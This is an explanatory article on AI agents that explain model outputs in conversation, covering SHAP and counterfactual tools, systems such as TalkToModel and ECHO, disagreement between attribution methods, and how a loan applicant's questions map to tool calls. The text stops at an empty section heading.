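# AI agents that explain model outputs in conversation, and how to train, test and guard them against hallucination

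## What an explaining agent does and what counts as a hallucination

An explaining agent is an AI system that answers a person's questions, in conversation, about why a model produced a particular output. The explained model may be a separate program, such as a bank's credit-scoring model, or the agent itself. The research field behind such agents, explainable AI, goes back to work on expert systems in the 1980s. It revived in the 2010s, as machine-learning models grew so complex that even specialists struggled to understand them.

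A model estimates a loan applicant's risk of default at 40 percent, and the bank turns her down. She asks why, and an agent replies that the size of the loan raised the estimate. She then asks whether her income counted against her, whether a smaller loan would have been approved, and why a neighbour who earns less was approved. Answering these questions requires different analyses of the model. She sees only the agent's answers, not the model or the analyses, so it matters whether those answers accurately describe the model and whether she could tell if they didn't.

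### From charts to conversation

An explanation tool is a program that analyses a model and returns numbers, examples or plots to explain it. It typically produces a bar chart of feature attributions, which are scores showing how far each input pushed a prediction up or down. The user gets one chart per prediction, with no follow-up.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He argued that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, and that people explain things to one another differently. He found that people ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. They expect to hear one or two causes selected from a great many, and the selection depends on the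 listener. In one experiment he describes, participants explained why a man named George had assaulted someone after a school fight. Those who thought their partner already knew about George's character talked about the circumstances of the fight, while those who thought their partner knew the circumstances talked about his character.

Saying too much can also weaken an explanation. Miller reports a study in which people predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week. Adding irrelevant details about the student made the predictions less extreme, as if the details had diluted the one relevant fact. The effect vanished when the experimenters said they had picked the details at random, which suggests that listeners normally assume a speaker mentions things for a reason. The study didn't test attribution charts, but if the finding carries over, a chart with twenty bars is a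 poor way to tell someone about the two that matter.

Miller illustrates this with an invented dialogue between a person and an agent that explains an image classifier. The person asks why the system labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the agent answers that the animal has eight legs. When the person asks how the system arrived at eight, the agent highlights the legs it counted. When the person asks why the animal isn't an octopus, the agent explains that the system only classifies arthropods. No single chart would have covered all three answers, and most of that information would have been unnecessary for someone who had only the first question.

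Users of explanation tools wanted something similar. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers who study models for financial decisions such as loan approval, for half an hour each. Twenty-five of the 26 disliked being unable to converse with an explanation, and 24 suggested interactive dialogue before the interviewers mentioned it. Twenty-four also wanted the system to state how accurate its explanations are.

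None of the interviewees had such a system in front of them when they described these wishes, and all were professionals rather than people whom a model had turned down. Their limited knowledge of their tools is perhaps more worrying. All of them used attribution methods in their work, but only eleven said they understood the technical details of one, LIME, and none understood the inner workings of any other. Few of them could have caught a fluent agent misdescribing what its tools do.

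*Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022) proposes a blueprint for such an agent, called a Mediator, which would explain models that process text. In its example, a classifier labels a film review positive, apparently because of the words "best" and "unpredictable". A user who asks which words mattered needs a feature attribution. One who asks what the opposite review would look like needs a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as replacing those words with "worst" and "predictable". A user who asks where the model learned this needs a similar review from the training data. The Mediator would give one short answer at a time to avoid overloading users, who could then ask for more.

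Each of those answers has a scope, the set of questions it can validly be used to answer. For example, the list of important words does not show which change would flip the label. This limit does little harm in a fixed chart, because users cannot ask the chart follow-up questions. In a conversation, the next question may fall outside the scope of the analysis the agent has just run, and the agent can still reply.

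### Three kinds of explaining agent

Explaining agents differ in where they get their evidence. A tool-running agent takes a question, picks an explanation tool, runs it on another model and puts the result into words, producing a text called an explanation narrative. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations* (2022) presents TalkToModel, an early dialogue system of this kind.

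A self-explaining agent gives its own account, called a self-explanation, of why it gave an answer or took an action. If the bank had let a language model make the lending decision and the applicant then asked that same model for its reasons, the reply would be a self-explanation. The model may simply write more text, without doing any analysis.

An activation reader is a language model trained to explain another neural network using its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input. The reader takes in these activations together with a question, such as what the network is about to do, and answers in ordinary language.

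Some systems don't fit neatly into one of these kinds. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) separates two jobs that a language model might do for a credit model. As a "translator", it receives the output of an explanation tool and has to preserve the ranking of the inputs. As an "autonomous explainer", it has to infer which inputs mattered without that output. A reader can check the translator's words against the tool's numbers, but to check an autonomous explainer or a self-explanation, someone would first have to produce such numbers.

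### The loan example in numbers

The attribution method that runs through much of this literature is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a result from game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the prediction. Write *v*(*S*) for the model's average prediction when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. The SHAP value of input *i*, out of a full set *F* of inputs, is

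$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when input *i* is added to the inputs already known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. A SHAP value is therefore the average effect of adding an input across all possible orderings. Order matters because models combine inputs. For example, adding the same income can change the prediction more when the known inputs already include a large loan.

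Suppose the credit model uses two inputs, loan size and income. When neither is known, the predicted risk of default is 0.20, the average over all applicants. For this applicant, the prediction is 0.50 when only her loan size is known, 0.15 when only her income is known, and 0.40 when both are known. The two inputs can be revealed in two orders, and each order gets half the weight.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Change due to loan size | Change due to income |
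|---|---|---|
| Loan size, then income | 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Income, then loan size | 0.40 − 0.15 = +0.25 | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | **+0.275** | **−0.075** |

The two values sum to +0.20, the rise from the average applicant's 0.20 to this applicant's 0.40. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require two other properties. A missing input must get no credit, and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's score must not fall. They showed that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of per-input effects, only the values in the formula have all three properties.

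The applicant's income lowered the estimate in both orders, but not by enough to offset the loan. An agent that tells her "your income raised your risk" is therefore making a false statement.

An agent can't answer her other questions from these numbers alone. The +0.275 compares knowing her loan size with not knowing it, so it doesn't show what the model would predict for a loan half as large. To find that out, the agent would have to run the model again. SHAP also compares her with the average applicant rather than with her neighbour. An agent could compare the two applications directly, but it could easily make the mistake of presenting the two bars as an explanation of the difference.

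### Faithful, plausible, hallucinated

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it agrees with what it reports on, and its plausibility is how convincing it sounds to a reader, whether or not it is true. Feldhus and colleagues argue for combining methods because natural-language explanations are more plausible, while some of the less readable methods are more faithful. They also warn that models that write out their own reasons usually learn from examples of reasons people found acceptable, so training rewards an acceptable reason even when it isn't how the model reached its prediction.

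For an explaining agent, a hallucination is a statement in an explanation that is false of, or unsupported by, what it claims to report. The word is usually used somewhat differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as a model stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence, and mostly means facts about the world. An explanation has to be checked against the model it explains. "People on low incomes default more often" could be true of borrowers and still be a hallucination if an agent gives it as the reason for a loan refusal that the model based on something else. If a badly built model marked applicants down for applying on a Tuesday, a faithful explanation would say so.

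The definition includes "unsupported" to cover claims such as "a loan of half the size would have been approved". This might be true, but if the agent never ran the model on the smaller loan, it has no grounds for saying so, and the applicant may well reapply because of the claim.

*Catch Me If You Can* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a study of a small reasoning model, uses a stricter test. It counts an explanation as hallucinated only if it scores high on plausibility and low on faithfulness. This test identifies the dangerous cases but misses false explanations that are also implausible. It also grades each explanation as a whole, although a narrative about a loan decision can describe nine inputs correctly and reverse the effect of the tenth. Judging each statement separately is more useful to an applicant who might act on the tenth.

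The false sentence about income is highly plausible because banks do refuse people over income, and a list of reasons for a refusal reads more smoothly if every item points towards refusal. The true version needs an awkward "but" in the middle, whereas "Your income and the size of the loan raised your risk" does not. Language models make this kind of mistake when writing such narratives. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the most common way they got an input's direction wrong was to present a favourable input as a reason for the adverse decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk explanations, points to evidence that readers prefer a written explanation to a table of attributions, and concludes that a wrong narrative is therefore worse than a wrong table.

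### Two places where the error can enter

Miller, following the psychologist Denis Hilton, divides explaining into two stages. The explainer works out why something happened, then conveys it to somebody else. An agent that runs tools goes through the same two stages, and either can fail. The tool's output may misrepresent the model being explained, or the agent may misrepresent the tool's output.

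"Your income raised your risk" is a failure in the wording, because the tool returned −0.075 and the language model wrote a sentence that fits a positive number. A person or a program can detect the mismatch by comparing the sentence with the tool's output.

Failures between the model and the tool's output are harder to see because they come from choices inside the tool. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. For SHAP, the assumption that often matters most is what it means for an input to be unknown. One option is to average the prediction over applicants who share the known inputs. The other is to fill in the unknown inputs with values drawn from applicants in general, ignoring any link between the inputs. The two options give the same result only if the inputs are statistically independent,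 which income and loan size rarely are.

A second credit model, which uses loan size but not income, shows how much this choice can matter. The average prediction is again 0.20 and this applicant's is 0.40. Suppose people with her income tend to ask for large loans, so the average prediction among them is 0.30. Under the option that accounts for this link, learning her income first moves the estimate from 0.20 to 0.30, while learning it after the loan size doesn't change the estimate. Averaging the two orders gives income a SHAP value of +0.05 and loan size +0.15. Under the option that ignores the link, income gets zero and loan size gets +0.20. Both pairs sum to 0.20, and each is correct by its own definition.

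An agent given the +0.05 now writes "your income raised your risk". This matches the tool's output, but the program never reads the income field, so the sentence is false of the program, at least as the applicant will understand it. If the agent had written "your income played no part", the sentence would have been true of the program, but a checker comparing the agent's words with the tool's numbers would have flagged it. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful therefore has to say whether it is faithful to the tool's output or to the explained model.

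Other gaps of this sort are well documented. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also note that most attribution methods measure association relative to some reference, and that interpreting the scores as the effect of changing an input requires further assumptions that users rarely see. Some tools give different results on a second run or after a tiny change to the input. As Lakkaraju and colleagues foresaw, a conversational agent built on such tools inherits these faults, even if its language model copies every number correctly.

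A self-explanation has no intermediate record, so it has to be checked directly against the explained model. An activation reader starts from a record, the activations, but no listener can read it. In neither case can the applicant, or an auditor acting for her, check the sentence against a number, as they easily could with the −0.075.

### What EU law promises the applicant

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The organisation that used the system, here the bank, must provide these explanations when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't explicitly require the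 explanations to be accurate. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already grants such a right, which a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc reads as a reference to the General Data Protection Regulation.

It is now less clear when the right begins. The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the text of Article 86. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended timetable, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and the postponement for high-risk systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it already applies. But the right depends on whether a system counts as high-risk under the Act's Annex III, and Cuatrecasas' law firm summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as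 the new date for those systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. A bank could argue that it has no "high-risk" system to explain until December 2027. The applicant could reply that the legislators postponed other parts of the Act but not Chapter IX.

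## How a question becomes a call to an explanation tool

Suppose an applicant who was refused a loan asks, "What would have got me the loan?" Explanation tools can't run on that question directly, so the agent has to choose one of several tools and work out its arguments from her words. A tool that searches for alternatives, for example, needs her application as a row of data, the outcome she wants and the number of alternatives to return. Designers have done this by matching questions to a list, translating them into a small formal language, and letting a language model call tools freely.

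Also, no tool can fully answer her question, because it is about the bank's decision and a tool can only analyse the model's estimate. Suppose the bank approves everyone whose estimated risk is below 0.25. A tool can then look for changes to her application that would bring the estimate down from 0.40 to below 0.25. But if a loan officer can overrule the model, no analysis of the model will reveal that.

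### Matching the question to a list

Several of these systems draw on the explainable AI (XAI) question bank, which Liao and colleagues compiled from the literature, reviews by practitioners and about 1,000 minutes of interviews with 20 designers. It holds 73 questions in ten categories, from "Why is this instance given this prediction?" to "What is the sample size?" In *From Black Boxes to Conversations* (2022), Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert assigned a source of information to as many of these questions as they could and built an agent that looks up the right source.

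The agent first replaces the names of inputs and outcomes with placeholders, so that a question about changing one's occupation becomes a question about changing some feature. It then converts the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network matches it to one of the known questions. If the network gives its best match a probability below 0.5, the agent asks the user to rephrase. Otherwise it runs the tool assigned to that question and puts the result into a template.

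The applicant's words should match "How should this instance change to get a different prediction?" The program would then run DiCE, which searches for small changes to an input that flip the prediction, and use the template to show her which item on her application to change and to what value. The placeholders don't help her, though, because the program recognises names only when the user types them exactly as the dataset spells them, and "the loan" is probably not the name of an input or an outcome.

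People rarely phrase a question exactly as it appears in a list, so Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3 write paraphrases and seven annotators rate them. This left 329 phrasings of 52 distinct questions. The best matcher identified 72 percent of them correctly, and 85 percent when the test covered only questions that need an explanation tool. Without the paraphrases in its training data, it identified 55 and 67 percent. None of the test phrasings came from someone using the system, so its accuracy may well be lower in actual use. A mismatch is also hard for the user to notice, because the answer is well formed even though it addresses a different question.

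An answer worded by a template can go beyond its evidence, even though no language model is involved. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts that a 39-year-old man earns at most $50,000, and he asks why it doesn't predict more. The agent replies that his age is too low and his type of employment unsuitable, and that the prediction would change if his age rose to at least 66.3 and he ran his own incorporated business. He can hardly act on that, and the words "at least" are unsupported. DiCE found one altered record, with an age of 66.3, that flips the prediction. That record doesn't show that 70 would work too, or that 60 wouldn't.

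*XAgent*, by Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, describes a web version that the same group built later. This version still matches questions to the question bank and fills in templates, so its language model, Llama-2, doesn't choose the tools. Llama-2 defines terms and rewords the finished answers, with instructions not to add or omit anything when rewording. The agent asks for missing details, such as which feature the user means, and if it can't match a question, it lists the five closest ones in the bank. The designers knowingly preferred an inaccurate definition to none, so a loan applicant who asks what "default" means may get a definition that differs from her lender's.

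### Translating the question into a formal language

Users can ask about too many combinations of conditions, inputs and numbers to list in advance, so *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to translate each question into a short program. For example, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. The programming language has 24 operations, which users can combine.

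Suppose the applicant is record 89 in the bank's data and the model calls successful applicants "good". Following the pattern that Slack and colleagues give for such questions, and written out in full, hers becomes:

`cfe(filter(test_data, id, 89, =), 10, good)`

The inner part selects her record. The outer part, whose name is short for "counterfactual explanation", calls DiCE to generate ten altered versions of the record that the model would label "good". TalkToModel runs the program and inserts the results into a template. If she has already asked about record 89, she doesn't need to repeat the number, because a separate operation retrieves the last selection.

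TalkToModel builds its grammar separately for each dataset. The grammar allows only the dataset's column names as input names and, for numeric inputs, only numbers that appear in the user's sentence. As the language model writes the program piece by piece, the system sets the probability of any continuation the grammar forbids to zero. The resulting program is always well formed, but it may not be the one the user meant.

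Slack and colleagues had no recorded conversations to train on, so they wrote 687 question templates and paired them with programs. Filling the blanks with a dataset's column names and values yields 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs. For the test, they wrote 50 questions per dataset, had crowd workers rephrase them, and removed poor versions, leaving between 146 and about 200 per dataset. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the reference program exactly.

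| Method of translation | German credit (%) | COMPAS, reoffending (%) | Diabetes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the program of the most similar training question | 16.5 | 21.9 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, shown five examples | 38.0 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| T5 Small, fine-tuned | 50.5 | 59.6 | 66.8 |
| T5 Base, fine-tuned | 61.0 | 54.1 | 73.2 |
| T5 Large, fine-tuned | 63.5 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
| T5 Large, program structures seen in training | 74.6 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
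| T5 Large, new program structures | 44.6 | 24.1 | 51.2 |

T5 Small has about a hundredth of GPT-J's parameters but beat it on every dataset, so training on the task mattered more than size. The best translator still got more than a third of the loan questions wrong, though the test required an exact match, and a different program can sometimes produce the same answer. In a user study, the system failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 utterances, but that count wouldn't include misread questions that still produced an answer.

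All these models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones do better. *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) pairs 1,179 questions about text models with programs that cover 31 operations. The best of the seven models tested, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, translated 93.8 percent of the test questions correctly. It first chose the main operation and was then given examples of that operation, and ordinary code checked its output against the expected format. Without that check, the same model scored 68.1 percent. The test questions didn't chain several operations, which limits the comparison with TalkToModel, whose hardest cases were new combinations.

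Text models need different tools from tabular models because their inputs are words instead of columns. In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues adapted TalkToModel to three text models, which classify remarks in a dialogue, answer yes-or-no questions and detect offensive tweets. They translated each question in two steps, recognising the operation and picking out its arguments. With this method, a model with 110 million parameters handled 79 to 84 percent of the questions that study participants typed, compared with 67 to 73 percent for a general model about 25 times its size.

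InterroLang's "rationalize" operation answers questions such as "In natural language, why is this text hateful?" It gives a language model the text and the classifier's label and asks for a reason. The language model doesn't examine how the classifier reached that label, so its answer is only a guess at a justification, but the user sees it in the same chat window as the attributions.

*ConvXAI* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that explains two models that comment on the abstracts of scientific papers. The agent handles ten types of question. In one example, a student asks which words led a model to label her sentence as a statement of purpose, and an attribution tool lists "examine", "paper" and four others. She then asks how to make the sentence read as background. The list shows her where to look, but suggesting an edit requires another tool, GPT-3, which proposes dropping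 the opening "in this paper, we examine" and adding "is yet to be explored". This suggestion is a counterfactual explanation only if the labelling model changes its label when run on the new sentence.

### Letting a language model choose the tools

*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, a written description of each tool and has it draft a plan, without using either the list or the grammar. Some tools are always available, including one that searches the explained model's source code and one that queries its data. ECHO creates the others by wrapping each function in the explained model's code as a tool. A language model writes the descriptions of these tools from the code, and the planner relies on them to choose which tools to use.

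The data tool also answers questions about the training data by having a language model write a new Python function, which ECHO then runs. Users can therefore ask for analyses the designers did not foresee, whereas TalkToModel can only combine operations from its grammar.

Three copies of GPT-4o mini, set to different levels of randomness, each draft a plan, and another call merges the drafts. The user can inspect the plan and add, remove or reorder tools before anything runs. If the plan includes a prediction, ECHO fills in the model's inputs from the question and prompts the user for any that are missing. After the tools run, a final round of language-model calls turns their results into an answer.

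For the applicant's question, ECHO would search the data for the record most like hers that has the outcome she wants, and describe the differences. Vanbrabant and colleagues concede that this is not ideal for fidelity and that a better method might look for the fewest changes. Another problem is that a lender's training data usually records whether past borrowers repaid, not what the model would predict for them. The model might refuse the similar borrower too, and the agent would have to run the model on that borrower's record to find out.

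Vanbrabant and colleagues demonstrate the system in three case studies, on a film recommender, a heart-disease classifier and a model of student performance. They include conversations that went wrong, but they report no error rate and hadn't yet tested the system on users.

### What each tool can and cannot answer

A tool's scope limits what the agent can truthfully say afterwards, no matter how the agent chose the tool. In this table, "the record" means the applicant's data as the model receives it.

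| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local attribution | The record and a reference group | A signed score for each input | What pushed my estimate above the average? | What if I had asked for less? |
| Global attribution | Many records | An average score or rank for each input | What matters most across all applicants? | What mattered for me? |
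| Counterfactual search | The record, the desired outcome and the inputs that may change | Altered records that get that outcome | What change would have got me the loan? | Is there no easier way? |
| Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve | The record, one input and a range of values | The prediction at each value | How does my estimate fall as the loan shrinks? | What if my income changed too? |
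| What-if prediction | The record with stated changes | One new prediction | Would a loan of 10,000 have been approved? | Which change should I make? |
| Similar cases | The record and a measure of similarity | The closest records in the data | What happened to people like me? | Did those cases shape the model's estimate for me? |
| Data and model facts | A request for a count, a score or documentation | A number or a description | How often is the model wrong? | Why was I refused? |

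An ICE curve is a series of what-if predictions. The tool keeps every other input fixed, moves one input through a range of values and plots the model's prediction at each step. Some of these predictions can be for combinations of inputs that don't occur in reality, such as a full-time salary for somebody who works two hours a week, and the curve doesn't mark which ones these are.

Global results are easy to misapply to a single person. In one of TalkToModel's example conversations, body mass index ranks 2.86 on average among the eight inputs to a diabetes prediction for patients over 30, but it could rank last for a particular patient in that group.

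Another mistake is to treat similar training examples as influential ones. A person who asks where a model learned something wants the training examples that influenced it. Calculating influence takes a lot of computation, so Feldhus and colleagues had InterroLang return the training texts closest in meaning to the user's text. Those texts may have had little effect on the prediction.

Some questions need a tool that isn't in the table. For example, an approved applicant might ask how much she could have borrowed and still been approved. For such questions, Nguyen and colleagues chose Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the prediction holds whatever the other inputs are. TalkToModel generates 100 counterfactuals and reports the smallest change among them. This only estimates the limit, because the search might have missed a smaller change that also flips the prediction.

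None of these tools, used alone, shows what would happen outside the model. Entering a smaller loan shows how the model's estimate changes, but not whether she would be less likely to default. A rise in her income might come with a new job, which would change other inputs too.

### Why an attribution does not give the effect of a change

As the loan example showed, a SHAP value doesn't reveal what the model would predict for a smaller loan. Two invented models that use only loan size show why. A quarter of applicants ask for 20,000, as the woman in that example did, a quarter ask for 10,000, and half ask for 4,000.

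| Loan size | Share of applicants | Model A's estimate | Model B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (hers) | 25% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average over applicants | | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **SHAP value of her loan size** | | **+0.20** | **+0.20** |

With a single input, the SHAP value is her estimated risk minus the average, or +0.20 in both models. But if she halves the loan, Model A's estimate stays at 0.30 and the bank refuses her, while Model B's falls to 0.20 and the bank approves. An agent can't distinguish the two models from the SHAP value alone.

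The estimates for 10,000 and 4,000 contain the answer. Each model's column is its ICE curve at three points. A counterfactual search limited to these amounts would return both smaller loans for Model B and only the 4,000 loan for Model A. The SHAP calculation uses the same estimates but averages them, which discards the detail the applicant needs.

Sarpong and Commey call confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

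### How a call goes wrong

An agent can pick the wrong tool even when every step looks reasonable. TalkToModel's designers report that their grammar covers 30 of the 31 core questions left in the XAI question bank after they excluded those about the system's social setting. One of the 30 is "Why are instance A and B given different predictions?" The program for this question calculates attributions for both records and contrasts them. For the applicant and her neighbour, this would repeat the mistake described earlier, because each set of attributions compares one person with the average. Nguyen and colleagues assign the same question to a counterfactual tool. The grammar can therefore express a program for each question it covers, but the program's output may not answer the question.

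ECHO's planner has a similar problem. When the user asked why a man named Bob was at risk of heart disease, each of the three draft plans had a plausible justification, but only one would have led to a correct answer. The merged plan happened to match that one. In the student case, ECHO used attribution tools to find the conditions under which a student would pass. Attributions may help identify which inputs to change, but confirming that the changes are enough requires a new prediction.

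Wrong arguments can be harder to spot than a wrong tool. Wang and colleagues asked all seven models to translate "Top 3 important features for id 3!" and none got it right with any approach. The correct program requests three features and leaves the attribution method at its default. Under the grammar constraint, models tended to get the number right but specify an attribution method the user hadn't requested. With the format check, the smaller models kept the default method but requested all the features.

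Such a slip could matter more to the applicant. TalkToModel's operation for what-if questions can increase an input, decrease it or set it to a value. If she asks about borrowing 5,000 less and the parser selects "set", the agent analyses a loan of 5,000 instead of 15,000. The prediction will be correct for that call but won't answer her question. TalkToModel's templates restate the conditions of the analysis, for example that the result is for patients over 30 with their body mass index increased by 10. A careful reader can catch a wrong argument that way, but the applicant couldn't if the agent replied only, "Yes, you would have been approved."

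Some questions have no suitable tool. Nguyen and colleagues found no method that met their criteria for 12 of the 73 questions in the question bank, including "What are the top rules it uses?" and questions about why the system uses or ignores a particular feature. The criteria included public code and wide applicability, so a specialised method might answer a few of these. But the people who built a bank's model would have to explain why it uses income. Other questions require knowledge of how the organisation uses the output, or studies of the system over time.

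An agent should decline such questions, and some designs make this easier than others. Nguyen and colleagues' agent can use its probability threshold to do so. TalkToModel's grammar constraint steers every sentence towards a valid program, even when none fits. ECHO's planner can skip the tools and answer directly, which is sensible for general questions about the system. But if it did this for a question about the applicant's own case, the language model would give a reason without any analysis.

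Generated code adds a further risk. If a tool call in ECHO crashes, the system tries again with the error message as guidance, up to a set number of times. Retrying doesn't help when code runs but compares the wrong columns, because the code returns a table of the wrong people without an error message. Users can open the record of each step, but a loan applicant may struggle to check a Python function.

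ECHO also shows that a correct call isn't enough. The heart-disease model is a decision tree, a chain of simple tests, and one tool returns its whole structure. Vanbrabant and colleagues asked what would happen if the patient's blood pressure rose to 110. The prediction flipped to "not at risk", with 93 percent certainty. They note that ECHO should have been able to infer this from the tree, which it already had. Running the model on the changed record was more reliable than having a language model read the tree.

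Finally, some tools change the system they are supposed to explain. On request, ECHO looked up the film *Inception* and changed a user's rating of it to 5. The operations in CoXQL include editing a record's label and retraining the model, though no system had implemented these when Wang and colleagues wrote. An agent with such tools that misreads a question could alter the model as well as misdescribe it, so an agent that a bank offers to applicants should have read-only access.

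### When the tools disagree

Even when the agent correctly chooses an attribution tool and gives it the right record, the answer depends on which attribution method the designers installed. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

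Twenty-four of the 25 participants thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, because different methods measure different things. They cared whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against refusal. The participant would have trusted the prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

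Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations *E*<sub>a</sub> and *E*<sub>b</sub> have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}(E_a, k) \cap \text{top}(E_b, k)|}{k}$$

Suppose one method ranks loan size, income and age highest, in that order, and another ranks loan size, years in work and income. They share two of three features, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only loan size has the same rank in both, so a stricter measure that also requires matching ranks is 0.33. An applicant who asked for the three main reasons would hear about her age from an agent using the first method, but about her years in work from an agent using the second.

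Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight types of predictive model, and found frequent disagreement across all of them. The median rank correlation below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey cite comes from this work. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do, so an applicant can hardly be expected to resolve such conflicts.

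Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are working correctly. LIME, another popular attribution method, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour close to the record. Suppose Model A gives the same estimate, 0.40, for every loan between 15,000 and 25,000. If LIME tries only amounts in that range, it will score loan size at about zero, because changing the amount doesn't change the estimate. SHAP gives loan size +0.20, because her loan is larger than most. An agent could turn these numbers into "loan size made no difference" and "loan size was the whole reason". Either sentence would be misleading unless the agent also stated what it was comparing.

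Even within a single method, the result depends on the baseline, the input used for comparison. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports that changing the baseline can make a relevant feature appear irrelevant. For example, if an applicant who asked for 20,000 is compared with another who asked for the same amount, loan size contributes nothing. Sarpong and Commey also describe a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. On their account, asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which requirements one prefers.

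TalkToModel settles the matter automatically unless the user names a method. It runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, then keeps the explanation with the highest score on this test:

$$\text{Faith} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big| f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m_k) \big|$$

*f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for the record *x*. The mask *m*<sub>k</sub> selects the *k* inputs with the highest scores in the explanation, ignoring sign, and ε<sub>n</sub> is a small random disturbance applied only to those inputs. The test averages the change in the prediction over *N* = 10,000 disturbances, then sums these averages for *k* from 1 to *K*, where *K* is half the number of inputs. If the highest-scored inputs are the ones that matter, disturbing them should change the prediction a lot.

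Slack and colleagues checked the selected explanations with a separate set of measures. On the diabetes data, disturbing the inputs ranked most important changed the prediction by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.083 for SHAP alone and at most 0.072 for LIME. The comparison favours their procedure somewhat, because the check also works by disturbing inputs. More seriously, the selection test ignores direction. Reversing every sign in an explanation leaves its score unchanged, so an agent can't use the test to settle the dispute over the bankruptcy or to determine whether income raised or lowered the applicant's risk.

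*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the predictive model so that attribution methods agree about it, with an adjustable degree of agreement. This would spare users some contradictory answers. But because the method changes the model, it doesn't help explain a decision that an existing model has already made. Agreement also doesn't prove that explanations are faithful, since two methods can share a mistaken assumption.

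An agent could run several methods and tell the user where they conflict, but the answer would be longer and less satisfying. It can mostly avoid such conflicts when answering the applicant's question. Two counterfactual tools may suggest different changes, but the agent can test each suggestion by running the model on the altered application. If the model is deterministic, it will give the same estimate for the same altered application, whichever program runs it.

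## How language models misreport a tool's output and how the errors are caught

After a tool returns its numbers, the agent has to put them into words. TalkToModel uses templates for this, but many newer systems give the numbers to a language model, which can explain what an input means and compare the loan applicant with other people. The language model can also misreport the numbers, as in the false claim that the applicant's income raised her risk. Researchers can measure these errors more easily than most hallucinations because they have the correct answer in a table.

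### Turning prose into claims a program can check

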